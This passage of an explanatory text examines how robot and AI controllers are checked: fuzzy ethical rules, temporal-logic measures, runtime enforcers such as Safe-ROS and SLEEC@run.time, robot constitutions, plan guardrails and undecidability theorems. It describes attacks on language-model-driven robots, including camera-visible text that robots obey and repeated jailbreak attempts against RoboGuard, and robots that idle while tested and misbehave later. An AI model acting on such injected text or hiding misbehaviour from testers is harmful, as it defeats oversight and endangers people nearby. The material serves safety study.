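Putting damage avoidance strictly first can be impractical. The underwater robot would never clean anything, because skipping a chain always carries less risk of damage than cleaning it. Zhao and colleagues instead set a limit on the risk and let the robot do as much work as it can below that limit. But the robot would then accept a 4.9% risk of catastrophe instead of a 0.1% risk in order to clean one more chain. A designer can reduce this problem by choosing a lower limit, or by using risk to decide between plans that clean the same number of chains.

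### Fuzzy rules

Some ethical rules depend on words that apply by degrees. In the rule about opening curtains, a user may be partly dressed or somewhat distressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true). A degree of 0.8 for "dressed" means that the user's clothes go most of the way towards what the user counts as dressed, not that there is an 80% chance the user is dressed.

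In their example, the user scores each kind of clothing and sets a threshold of 0.8 for being dressed. A top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a dress 1 and socks 0.1. A shirt and trousers come to 0.9, so the user counts as dressed. The published algorithm adds each distinct score only once, so that extra pairs of socks don't count. But if a user gives tops and trousers 0.5 each, the algorithm adds 0.5 only once, and the robot wrongly treats someone in a shirt and trousers as undressed.

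For distress, the robot uses the person's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature:

1. It works out how far each reading counts as low, medium or high, and how far the person counts as young, middle-aged or old. A reading can be partly medium and partly high.
2. It applies rules such as "if the person is old and all three readings are high, distress is high". Each rule's weight is the degree of its least true condition.
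3. It averages the rules' conclusions by weight, counting low distress as 0.2, medium as 0.5 and high as 0.8.

In Assadi and Inverardi's example, the result is 0.635. This is above their threshold of 0.6 for "highly distressed", so the robot opens the curtains although the user is undressed.

They chose a threshold of 0.6 because they take "high" to outweigh "medium" above that value. But if only "medium" and "high" rules apply, with equal weight, their formula gives (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65. At 0.635, "medium" therefore weighs slightly more. With a threshold of 0.65, the robot would have kept the curtains closed.

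The readings are also doubtful evidence of distress. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate between 90 and 153 counts as medium. That is the usual target range during exercise, 50% to 85% of a maximum of 180, so a pulse of 140 would not count as high even in someone lying in bed. A fever or a brisk walk could also raise the readings of someone who is content. Assadi and Inverardi report no trial with users, which would be needed to check whether the scores match what people feel.

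Fuzzy logic has an advantage over a single yes-or-no measure because people can inspect the scores and users can set their own standard for being dressed. But the robot must still either open the curtains or leave them closed, so the final decision needs a hard cutoff. Someone must also decide how much distress justifies exposing a person, which cannot be determined from the degrees of truth.

### How badly did the car break the law?

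Engineers can measure a car's obedience to the law in several ways, the simplest being a yes-or-no answer. This matches the form of a legal verdict, but it treats a car that was 1 km/h over the limit the same as one that was 40 km/h over. Signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic for quantities that vary over time, can also give a number called robustness. This number is positive when the car obeys a rule and negative when the car breaks it, and its size shows by how much.

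For "always drive at 50 km/h or less", the robustness is the smallest value of 50 minus the speed at any time on the trip. "Always" takes the smallest margin, while "eventually" takes the largest, because one good moment is enough. Take two 10-kilometre trips:

| | Steady 52 km/h | Mostly 48 km/h, but briefly up to 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the rule? | no | no |
| Robustness | −2 km/h | −15 km/h |
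| Time over the limit | 11.5 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Separate violations | 1 | 1 |

The short burst of speed scores worse on robustness, and the steady speeding scores worse on time over the limit. Which is worse depends on the purpose. A single burst to 65 outside a school could be more dangerous than a slight excess on an empty road, but neither measure accounts for the school.

Robustness is most useful while engineers are developing a car. A runtime monitor can warn that a margin is shrinking before the car breaks the rule. A test program can also change a simulated scene in whichever direction lowers the robustness, which finds violations much faster than random testing.

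Combining rules brings back the problem of scales. If a car must obey a speed limit and keep its distance, its robustness for both together is the smaller of the two margins. But 3 km/h and 2 metres are not directly comparable, so engineers have to rescale them, and the scales they choose determine which violation counts as worse. Measuring degrees of compliance is hardly useful for the school bus rule. The signal is either on or off, and most people would not consider it better for a car to stop halfway past the bus than not to stop at all.

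The robustness value also depends on how engineers have interpreted the law. At 72 km/h, the two formulas for a safe following distance gave about 7 and 40 metres, and no court has chosen between them. A car following at 20 metres has a robustness of about +13 metres under the first formula, which makes it comfortably legal, and about −20 metres under the second, which makes it a serious violation.

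Companies and regulators can count a whole fleet's violations per mile, but miles are often the wrong denominator. Suppose a car meets ten stopped school buses in 10,000 miles and illegally passes two. That is one violation per 5,000 miles, but one for every five stopped buses. Driving more miles on roads without school buses would lower the rate per mile without making children any safer. Violations per stopped bus is a better measure, although counting the buses takes more work. By the 3/p rule, a company that wanted to show that its cars illegally pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped buses would need a record of about 3,000 stopped buses without a violation.

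None of these measures records why the car broke the rule. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, argue that certifiers sometimes need to know. A car may speed because it has stored the wrong speed limit, or because it believes that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. They mention that German law at the time did not allow speeding even to save a life, so both cars would have broken it. The first car would still need a better map or sign reader, whereas the second was following its priorities, and someone would have to decide whether to change them.

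## How can a robot be checked when its controller is learned or too complex to verify?

An investigator can find out why a robot broke a rule only if its reasons are readable, as the beliefs and plans of an agent program are. Many robots now run on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Even hand-written navigation software can be too large to prove correct. The common solution is to leave the controller unverified and place a small, verified program between it and the motors.

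### A small program in front of the motors

Suppose the hospital's meal robot has a learned controller that requests a speed v, and the limit is 0.8 metres per second. A one-line program can send the motors

min(v, 0.8)

instead. This is never more than 0.8, whatever v is, so engineers can prove that the robot never receives a command to go faster without knowing anything about the controller. The proof also survives every retraining. It covers only the command, though, and a robot on a steep ramp might still roll faster.

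This program is a runtime enforcer, because it changes what the robot does. A runtime monitor, such as one built with ROSMonitoring, would only report that the controller had commanded 1.1 metres per second. Monitors suit testing and rules that have no known good automatic correction. An enforcer needs a safe replacement for whatever it blocks, and it has to act in time. This is easy when limiting speed, because a slower speed is always available, but harder when preventing a collision, because the enforcer has to start braking while there is still room to stop.

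### A robot that inspects nuclear stores

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built an enforcer for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. They borrowed the idea from nuclear and chemical plants, where separate safety functions intervene when a process becomes dangerous. The robot's main controller is the standard ROS navigation software, which estimates its position from laser scans and plans a path. Noise or a wrong position estimate can make the robot steer into obstacles, even though the controller isn't a neural network.

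The safety system has one requirement, that the robot stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. Three small programs implement it:

1. A Java program reads the laser scanner. If the shortest distance is below 5 centimetres, it gives an agent program the belief "too close".
2. The agent program has a single plan. When it believes "too close", it sends a stop signal and adds the belief "stopped".
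3. An interceptor sits between the navigation software and the motors. It normally forwards speed commands unchanged, but after a stop signal it replaces them with zero until the signals cease.

The team wrote the requirement in FRET and used AJPF to check that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. They then modelled the interceptor in Dafny and proved that it sends only zero speeds after a stop request and otherwise changes nothing.

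These proofs do not establish the full requirement. AJPF cannot express explicit times, so "immediately" became "eventually", and an agent that waited an hour would satisfy the property. The agent also adopts the belief "stopped" as soon as it has sent the signal, even if the wheels are still turning. In the code Benjumea and colleagues publish for the AJPF check, the simulated surroundings can supply the belief "stopped" but never "too close". If that code is complete, the property holds trivially, because its condition never arises. The model checker then adds very little, since the agent has only one plan and a reader can see that it would respond correctly.

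The Dafny proof covers a hand translation of a Python program, like the earlier proofs about the debris-grasping arm. The Dafny version also has no step that ends the stop when signals cease, so the proof does not cover the moment when the robot starts moving again.

None of the proofs relates the 5 centimetres to the robot's speed. If the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s², it travels 0.1v + v²/4 metres before it stops. This distance is 5 centimetres at about 0.29 metres per second. At 0.8 metres per second, the robot would need 24 centimetres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle even if every program worked as proved.

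In the trials, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. In a simulated waste store, the safety system stopped it so often that the team adjusted the navigation software to avoid unsafe areas. Even then, the safety system had to step in several times. In the laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. Benjumea and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran or how close the robot came to the obstacles. The frequent stops in simulation show that the safety system was needed, but also that it had become a routine part of navigation rather than a last resort.

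### Nine rules for a rehabilitation robot

An enforcer for ethical and social rules has to start actions as well as block them, because stopping the robot is a poor response to most of these rules. For example, a robot that stands still does not help a patient whose blood sugar is dangerously low. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcer of this kind, SLEEC@run.time. In the paper's scenario, a humanoid robot guides people with diabetes through exercises and meals in a rehabilitation centre. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends the robot their heart rate, activity and glucose trends.

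The team wrote nine SLEEC rules for the robot. For example, it must close the door before a training session if the patient cares about privacy, and it must not share medical data with unauthorised people. A compiler turns the rules into an abstract state machine, a mathematical model made of "if this condition holds, make this change" statements. A simulator can run the model directly, so the team checks the same rules that later govern the robot.

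The enforcer repeats four steps:

1. It monitors the sensors and converts their readings into the conditions the rules use. A room at 26 °C or above, for instance, counts as "too warm".
2. It analyses the situation by running the model for one step, which determines which rules apply.
3. It plans by listing the responses those rules require.
4. It executes the list by turning each response into tasks for the robot's own software, which puts them ahead of whatever it had planned.

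The fourth step makes this enforcer weaker than the interceptor in Safe-ROS, which controls what reaches the motors. SLEEC@run.time depends on the robot's own software to carry out the tasks, and could not do them itself if a learned controller did them badly.

### A rule that encourages an injured patient

Under one rule, if a patient is not exercising during a training session, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute, with three exceptions. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they want to continue. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

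De Sanctis and colleagues follow Troquard and colleagues in counting an exception only if all the earlier ones hold, whereas in the SLEEC language the last exception that holds wins. For a patient with a physical problem, the two readings give different results:

| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | What this robot does | What it would do if the last exception won |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | shows the next exercise | alerts a nurse |
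| yes | no | encourages the patient | alerts a nurse |
| yes | yes | alerts a nurse | alerts a nurse |

The team chose this order to avoid needless interruptions and to distinguish a lack of motivation from a real problem. They expect other parts of the robot's software to handle severe problems. But in the first two rows the robot already has information that the patient has a physical problem, and avoiding interruptions is a weak reason to urge someone with a strained knee to do a few more repetitions.

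The mealtime rule has the same structure. It tells the robot to alert a nurse about a risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) only if the patient is asleep and in the dreaming stage. A patient who is awake and at risk gets a reminder to eat. Four researchers who have published on SLEEC rules reviewed the set and found it generally correct and effective, so this kind of mistake is evidently easy to miss.

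### How well and how fast the enforcer works

The team ran 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, and the enforcer gave the expected response in all of them. By the 3/p rule, its error rate on such tests is below 0.4% with 95% confidence. However, the expected responses came from the same interpretation of the rules as the enforcer's, so encouraging a patient with a strained knee counted as a success. The tests are therefore good evidence that the software follows the rules as written, but they do not measure whether the robot behaves ethically.

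The robot received its instructions an average of 76 milliseconds after a change in conditions, and within 93 milliseconds in 99% of cases. Running the model took less than 2 of the 76 milliseconds. The tests used a small wheeled TurtleBot with invented sensor readings, connected by Wi-Fi to a workstation that ran the enforcer.

The team also generated 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, counting each default and each exception as one clause. The model's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. This hardly matters for the rehabilitation robot, which has only 23 clauses. A delay of 76 milliseconds is harmless when a robot greets someone or closes a door. But at 0.8 metres per second, the meal robot travels 6 centimetres in that time, which is more than the safety margin in Safe-ROS. Preventing collisions therefore requires a separate, faster enforcer.

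The team then tried the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid made by PAL Robotics. ARI displayed an exercise and asked the user how to proceed when the rule required it. This prototype doesn't yet enforce time limits, including the one-minute rest. The demonstration showed that the parts fit together, but it wasn't a trial with patients.

### Changing a rule while the robot is working

The enforcer's rules are in a separate file, so they are easy to replace. To protect injured patients, for instance, the centre could add a rule to suspend the session and alert a nurse if the exercises have caused a physical problem. The compiler would translate the new rule set, and someone would upload it to the server that runs the model. This would not require changing the robot's software or stopping the enforcer.

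The new rule would conflict with the old one because a patient who stopped early would trigger both "encourage" and "suspend". The team's tools can detect the conflict if someone states that the two responses must never occur together, as De Sanctis and colleagues did for opening and closing a door. The centre would then limit the old rule to patients without a physical problem.

Rules that are easy to change are useful because patients' wishes differ and reviewers miss things. But each change needs the same checks as the original rules, and a nurse in a hurry might skip those checks. A hacker with access to the server could also replace all the rules, which is the danger Vanderelst and Winfield raise about ethical robots.

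### What can be proved about a neural network

Engineers can sometimes verify the network itself. A network consists of units called neurons, and a common kind adds up weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Suppose a tiny network with two neurons chooses the meal robot's speed v from the distance d to the nearest obstacle:

h₁ = max(0, d − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, d − 1.3)

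v = h₁ − h₂

The property is that v is at most 0.8 for every distance from 0 to 5 metres. A quick method bounds each neuron separately. At most h₁ is 4.5 and at least h₂ is 0, so v is at most 4.5. That is true but useless, because h₁ and h₂ depend on the same distance and cannot take those values together. An exact method considers each neuron's "zero" and "above zero" cases:

- If d is at most 0.5, both neurons output zero and v = 0.
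- If d is between 0.5 and 1.3, v = d − 0.5, which is at most 0.8.
- If d is above 1.3, v = (d − 0.5) − (d − 1.3) = 0.8.

This proves the property for every distance. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, too many to check one by one, so practical tools use quick bounds to rule out most combinations and split only the rest.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied exact reasoning to 45 networks designed to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each had 300 neurons and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. For most of the networks, the paper proved properties such as "if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises that there is no conflict". Verification tools have since improved greatly, and the benchmarks in their yearly competition have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about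 138 million parameters.

The proofs about image classifiers are much weaker. Nobody can write "this picture contains a person" as a formula about pixels, so there is no general property to prove. Engineers instead take one picture and prove that no small change to its pixels alters the network's classification. This rules out some kinds of deliberate manipulation and sensitivity to noise, but only for pictures nearly identical to that one. A network could pass the check on a thousand pictures and still fail to detect a person in dark clothing in another.

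Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Engineers verified neural networks that label parts of its sonar images, and some aspects of how the vehicle behaves when sensing, control and movement affect one another. They combined this with simulation, runtime monitoring and a structured safety argument, because other things besides the networks can go wrong when currents push the vehicle around.

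### Constitutions for robots

The newest robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction such as "clear the table" into motor commands. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, has 7 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as VGG-16. Nobody can prove that such a model will clear the table safely, so developers give it written rules and test how well it applies them.

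In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call such a set of rules a constitution. It is written in ordinary language, so it can address hazards that depend on meaning, such as putting bleach next to food. They generated constitutions automatically from real-world data, then amended the rules to add nuance. For example, a rule against touching knives might gain an exception for putting them away.

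To test the constitutions, researchers at Google DeepMind built the ASIMOV benchmark, which has 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions and is based on real scenes and hospital injury reports. With the best generated constitution, the model agreed with people's judgements in 84.3% of cases, which was better than with no constitution or with one written by people. A language model still has to decide whether an action breaks the rules, and it can get that wrong, so a constitution is not an enforcer in the sense of Safe-ROS.

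*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, with written injury scenarios, images that test whether a model respects physical limits, and videos of injuries. The scenarios draw on reports from about 100 American hospitals, so the benchmark reflects real accidents. But most injuries don't involve robots, so hazards specific to robots, such as a gripper crushing a hand, may be under-represented. Google's own models also generated the test material, so hazards they rarely depict could be missing.

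In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model that gives orders to other robot software. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the model must refuse tasks that break operating limits, trigger a protective stop when hardware fails or someone comes too close, avoid infeasible or unfamiliar tasks, and ask for help when an instruction is ambiguous. These requirements are closer to the duties of a safety system than the earlier task of judging whether an action is acceptable.

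Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. They also report that it follows safety instructions and detects people better than its predecessor and other leading models. This is useful progress, but the model doesn't replace a fast sensor. Its average error in locating the moment of an event in a video was 0.96 seconds. This isn't a measurement of how long the robot takes to stop, but if a stop did come 0.96 seconds late, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second and a robot arm moving at 1 metre per second would come about 2.5 metres closer together.

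### Success at a task is not safety

In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a newer model that Google says improves robots' dexterity, reliability and safety. Developers mostly judge such models by how often they complete a task, but this gives little information about how the robot did it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, which checks recordings of simulated robots against temporal-logic properties. Tabletop robots that succeeded at over 90% of their tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of runs. In a simulated kitchen, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety condition.

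Formal properties are useful even for systems that nobody can verify, because they are exact. A program can check thousands of runs against them, but the results cover only those runs.

Other benchmarks test whether a robot refuses dangerous requests. SafeAgentBench has 750 simulated household tasks, 450 of them hazardous, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that, with GPT-4, the most cautious of nine agents rejected 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks. Another agent, ProgPrompt, rejected 7% and caused the hazard in 51%. In the other 42% it neither refused nor caused the hazard, so a more capable agent that refused as rarely would be more dangerous.

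The problem persists in models newer than GPT-4. *When the World Is the Test Suite* also reports attacks on agents running GPT-6-series models. Human judges rated the attacks successful in 72% to 94% of cases, and the models refused none. In another test, a leading model controlled a robot arm directly, and the researchers halted the trial after the model's unsafe actions damaged hardware.

Refusing is also too simple a standard for many situations. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, argue that yes-or-no judgements do not show whether a model understands a hazard and can respond to it. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks about a single scene and 540 about situations that develop over time. Tests like these are more demanding, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* points out that most benchmarks for robots still take place in simulated homes.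 A good score there may not carry over to a hospital ward.

### Unlawful and discriminatory choices

Some of the worst choices a robot can make involve no physical hazard that a distance sensor could detect. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on decisions a robot might face, such as whom to rescue, whom to trust and which tasks to assign to whom. The models' answers depended on disability, nationality, religion and other protected characteristics. For example, models labelled "mute" people, but not "able-bodied" people, as untrustworthy.

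Models were also asked whether a robot should carry out harmful instructions, and they accepted some that were dangerous or illegal, including taking away a person's mobility aid. A robot could do that slowly and gently enough to stay within any limits on speed and force.

The models are now at least two years old, and the researchers questioned them in text rather than running them on robots. Current models may well refuse more of these instructions. The study still shows a gap in the enforcer approach, because an enforcer stops only what its rules describe. A hospital could add the rule "do not take a walking frame from its user", which a robot could check if it recognised the frame and the user. Discrimination is harder to catch this way because bringing one patient's meal last, for example, is discrimination only if the robot would have treated a patient of another nationality differently.

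### Checking a plan before the robot moves

Many robots use one model to write a plan and other software to carry it out, so the plan can be checked before the robot acts on it. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) describes an early system that enforced temporal-logic constraints on robots driven by language models. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes a later one, RoboGuard, in which a separate, trusted language model turns general safety rules into temporal-logic formulas for the robot's current surroundings. A conventional program then checks the plan against the formulas and changes it if it violates them.

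When the planner was attacked with prompts designed to make it produce harmful plans, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, without making the robot worse at safe tasks. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one success.

The comparison between plan and formula is exact, but a language model wrote the formula. Take the rule "do not block emergency exits". In a building where door 3 is an exit, the formula might be

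G ¬(parked ∧ at_door_3)

If the robot's map doesn't mark door 3 as an exit, the formula will not include door 3, and a plan to park there will pass the check.

### When perception fails

An enforcer can act only on what the robot's perception detects, and a missing exit on a map is one example of this weakness. In Safe-ROS, the navigation software and the safety system use the same laser scanner. If the scanner misses a glass door, the navigation software drives the robot towards it and the safety system does not intervene. The safety system also triggers a stop based on a 5-centimetre distance measured from the scanner, so if the scanner sits 20 centimetres behind the front bumper, an obstacle can touch the bumper without triggering a stop. Benjumea and colleagues plan to use separate computers and sensors in a final version.

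Giving safety checks separate sensors matters more than adding more checks. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. If three independent checks each miss one hazard in ten, all three will miss the same hazard one time in a thousand. But if they rely on the same camera, they will all miss a person outside its view, and the share of hazards that all three miss could be close to one in ten.

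*When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an attack called CHAI, which places misleading text in view of a robot's camera so that the robot obeys it. The same text could also mislead a guardrail that relies on the robot's own model to interpret the scene.

### When blocking an action does harm

Even an enforcer with perfect information can do harm by intervening. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may still be unsafe after it stops, particularly near a hazard. A meal robot that stops in a doorway during a fire could block people's escape. Engineers therefore have to specify a safe state for each situation, and the enforcer needs a way to bring the robot into that state.

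Household tasks have the same problem. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) criticises guardrails that only block actions, because they abort the task and are poor at handling hazards that develop during it. If a robot has turned on a hob to make soup and a guardrail then cancels the task, the hob may stay on, so the robot has to turn it off before stopping. IS-Bench, a benchmark of such situations, covers 388 risks in 161 household scenarios and checks whether the robot deals with each risk at the right point. On this benchmark, prompting models to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

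False alarms are another drawback. Suppose an enforcer reads its sensor ten times a second and wrongly detects an obstacle once in 1,000 readings. It will stop the robot needlessly about every 100 seconds, and staff will soon want to turn the enforcer off. If it waits for two detections in a row, and the errors are independent, false stops become about a thousand times rarer, roughly one a day. But the robot then reacts a tenth of a second later, and at 0.8 metres per second it travels another 8 centimetres towards anyone in front of it.

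## Are there properties that no checker can establish?

Engineers put enforcers in front of learned controllers because the controllers are too large to verify. Faster computers and better tools will ease that problem but can't remove it. Mathematicians have proved that, for almost any requirement on what programs do, no checker can give the right answer for every program.

### Rice's theorem

The best-known result of this kind is that no checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, loops forever if the answer is "finishes", and finishes if the answer is "loops". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

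Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to behaviour in general: no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. "Never command a speed above 0.8 metres per second" is such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 1,000 lines, which are easy to check.

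The theorem holds because a controller can run any program X in the background and command 2 metres per second if X ever finishes. That controller obeys the speed limit only if X never finishes, so a checker that could verify the limit for every controller could also tell whether any given program finishes.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says there is no such number. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture was still unproved in November 2026, and certifying the program as safe would require proving it.

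Running a program for long enough reveals any violation of a prohibition, but a run without violations never rules out a later one. Duties can be harder to check. Pérez-Acle proves that if every request must "eventually" get an answer, no checker can confirm all the programs that comply or all those that don't, since a request that is still waiting might yet get its answer. Adding a deadline makes failures detectable, because if a meal must arrive within 20 minutes, anyone with a clock can confirm that it is late.

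### Why robots need their own theorem

Rice's theorem doesn't cover robots directly, as van Leeuwen and Wiedermann point out in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (2021). The theorem is about programs that take an input, compute and finish, whereas a robot's program keeps interacting with its surroundings for as long as the robot is on. The robot's program must also choose each action in finite time, so it can't wait for a calculation that might never end.

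In one model, a robot repeatedly senses its situation, plans and acts. An observer can read the robot's program and watch the robot for any finite time. A property such as "always acts legally" is non-trivial when some robot has it but would lose it if engineers replaced that robot's actions with others.

If robots had unlimited memory, no algorithm could always tell whether a robot will keep behaving properly. The proof resembles the one for Rice's theorem. A robot could behave properly while running 100 steps of some calculation in every cycle, then switch to improper actions if the calculation ever finished. Every cycle would end on time, but predicting the switch would require knowing whether the calculation finishes, which no algorithm can determine in every case. However, the calculation may need more and more memory, and a real robot has a limited amount.

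The main result therefore allows for limited memory. It concerns messages between robots. Suppose one robot faces a dilemma in which going left is the ethical choice, and another robot is about to advise it. A checker receives both programs and the relevant data, and must decide whether the advice will be ethical. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann design a robot, type A, that works as follows:

1. It reads the program of the robot it is about to advise.
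2. It asks the checker whether a robot with that program would give ethical advice in its place.
3. If the answer is yes, it advises "go right". If the answer is no, it advises "go left".

When one type-A robot advises another, the question in step 2 is about the advice that the first robot is about to give. If the checker answers that the advice is ethical, the advice becomes unethical, and if it answers that the advice is unethical, the advice becomes ethical, so the checker is wrong either way. The argument doesn't use the halting problem or depend on how the checker works, so it would apply even to a checker that was not a computer.

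It does need several assumptions:

- Engineers can build new robot programs from parts of existing ones.
- A robot can read the program, internal state and situation of the robot it advises.
- Any command whose conditions are met has some chance of running, so the robot does eventually give the advice.
- There is an agreed list of exceptional situations, in which the advice depends only on the robot receiving it and not on the adviser's own state.
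- The checker always answers yes or no, and never "I don't know".
- The checker is small and fast enough for a robot to use.

A hospital could easily avoid the last of these by running a checker that needs far more memory than the robot has, on a computer the robot cannot contact. The robot could then neither contain the checker nor consult it. This is compatible with Pérez-Acle's result for ordinary programs, which is that a checker that is always right about programs with a certain amount of memory needs at least roughly that much itself.

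An ethical governor, the kind of component Arkin proposed for blocking unethical plans, can inspect a robot's advice after the robot has chosen it. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's checker has to predict the advice beforehand, so they go too far when they also conclude that nobody can rely on an ethical governor. For example, a filter that blocks the message "go right" would work on a type-A robot.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, proved a closer analogue of Rice's theorem by treating a robot's behaviour as an endless stream of inputs and responses. They also considered a tester who reads the program and puts the robot through trials. If idling is acceptable behaviour, a robot can make either verdict wrong by idling until it learns the verdict, then misbehaving if it was "yes" and idling forever if it was "no". Testers can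 prevent this by not telling the robot the verdict, but a robot could also wait until a certain date to misbehave.

### The engineer and the railway switch

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, find a similar limit using variations on the trolley problem. In one, a villain is pulling a lever to send a trolley towards some workers, and a bystander can stop her only by shooting her. The bystander doesn't know that the switch has rusted solid, so shooting the villain would injure her needlessly. A human would make this mistake as easily as a robot, because both would lack the necessary information.

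In the final variation, the same villain says she has reformed. She has written the software for a new automatic switch and gives a robot guard the complete source code. If the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working, the guard must keep her in custody. Otherwise, it must release her and let her install the switch. The guard has all the information that determines the right choice. But she could have written the software to misdirect a train only if some other program finishes, so no robot guard can always find the right answer, however long it takes.

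A guarantee that the software always responds quickly doesn't help the guard. Given an input of n signals, the software can run the other program for n steps and misdirect the train if that program has finished by then. Each response takes time roughly proportional to n, but the guard has to consider inputs of every length.

Englert and colleagues accept that such cases may be rare, and they make no claim about whether a human guard would do better. Their dilemma also gives the guard only two options, whereas a real railway could let the engineer go home and refuse to install her software until she proved it safe. They similarly recommend requiring manufacturers of autonomous machines to supply a specification, the software, and a machine-checkable proof. Checking such a proof is routine, though finding one may be very hard.

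### What engineers can still verify

All these theorems concern a single checker that must be right about every program of some broad kind, so they don't prevent anyone from verifying a particular robot. In *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable*, the legal scholar Brennan (2023) notes that people can decide compliance for some AI systems on some inputs, "just not all the time". For example, the one-line program that caps the meal robot's speed is easy to verify, although no checker could verify the speed limit for every possible controller.

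Engineers can also check a finite model completely. A model with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so without new inputs it must return to an earlier state within 2^m steps and repeat itself from then on. If the model takes inputs, a model checker has to search all the reachable states. This was easy for the power-saving delivery robot, which has eight states, but 100 bits allow about 10³⁰ states, and searching that many is possible only in principle.

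*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) recommends building AI systems from parts and operations already proved safe, and requiring those systems always to halt. An ordinary neural network meets the halting requirement because it performs a fixed amount of calculation. If its input has L bits, a program could in theory test all 2^L inputs. The collision-avoidance networks checked with Reluplex have five inputs, which at 32 bits each make about 10⁴⁸ combinations, and Reluplex is useful because it doesn't have to list them.

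However, halting alone does not make a program checkable. The software for the railway switch halts on every input, but the guard still can't decide whether it is safe. The neural network is checkable because it halts and its inputs have a fixed size. Melo and colleagues also suggest a less demanding method, a runtime enforcer that replaces any output a "judge" program rejects with one that it accepts. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

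Another option is for the checker to reject any program whose safety it cannot decide. Linux does this with the eBPF verifier, which admits small programs into the core of the operating system only if it can prove them safe. As a result, it rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle proves that every such checker must do so, using a program that searches for its own safety certificate and misbehaves if it finds one. A sound checker can never issue that certificate, so the program searches forever and is therefore safe. Robot engineers can usually accept such rejections, because they can rewrite a program that the checker cannot prove safe.

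Pérez-Acle tested how often ordinary programs would cause trouble for a checker, using 2.2 million short random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but running each for 128 steps missed none. Programs written specifically to defeat a checker always defeated the seven checkers that took shortcuts. Only the checker that ran them for the full time allowed was always right. Random programs are not much like robot software, but the results suggest that engineers should worry more about a dishonest supplier than about meeting an undecidable case by chance.

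Software that modifies itself raises a further problem. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that a fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, but that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. This is a good reason to repeat the checks after every update, but it doesn't rule out lasting guarantees for particular designs. For example, if a robot can rewrite its controller but not its speed limiter, a proof about the limiter remains valid.

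### The gap between the model and the world

Even a successful proof covers only the model and its assumptions. For example, the proof that the meal robot can stop from full speed within 24 centimetres assumes a dry floor. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking, it needs 40 centimetres. The proof contains no error, but it doesn't apply to the wet floor because its assumption is false there.
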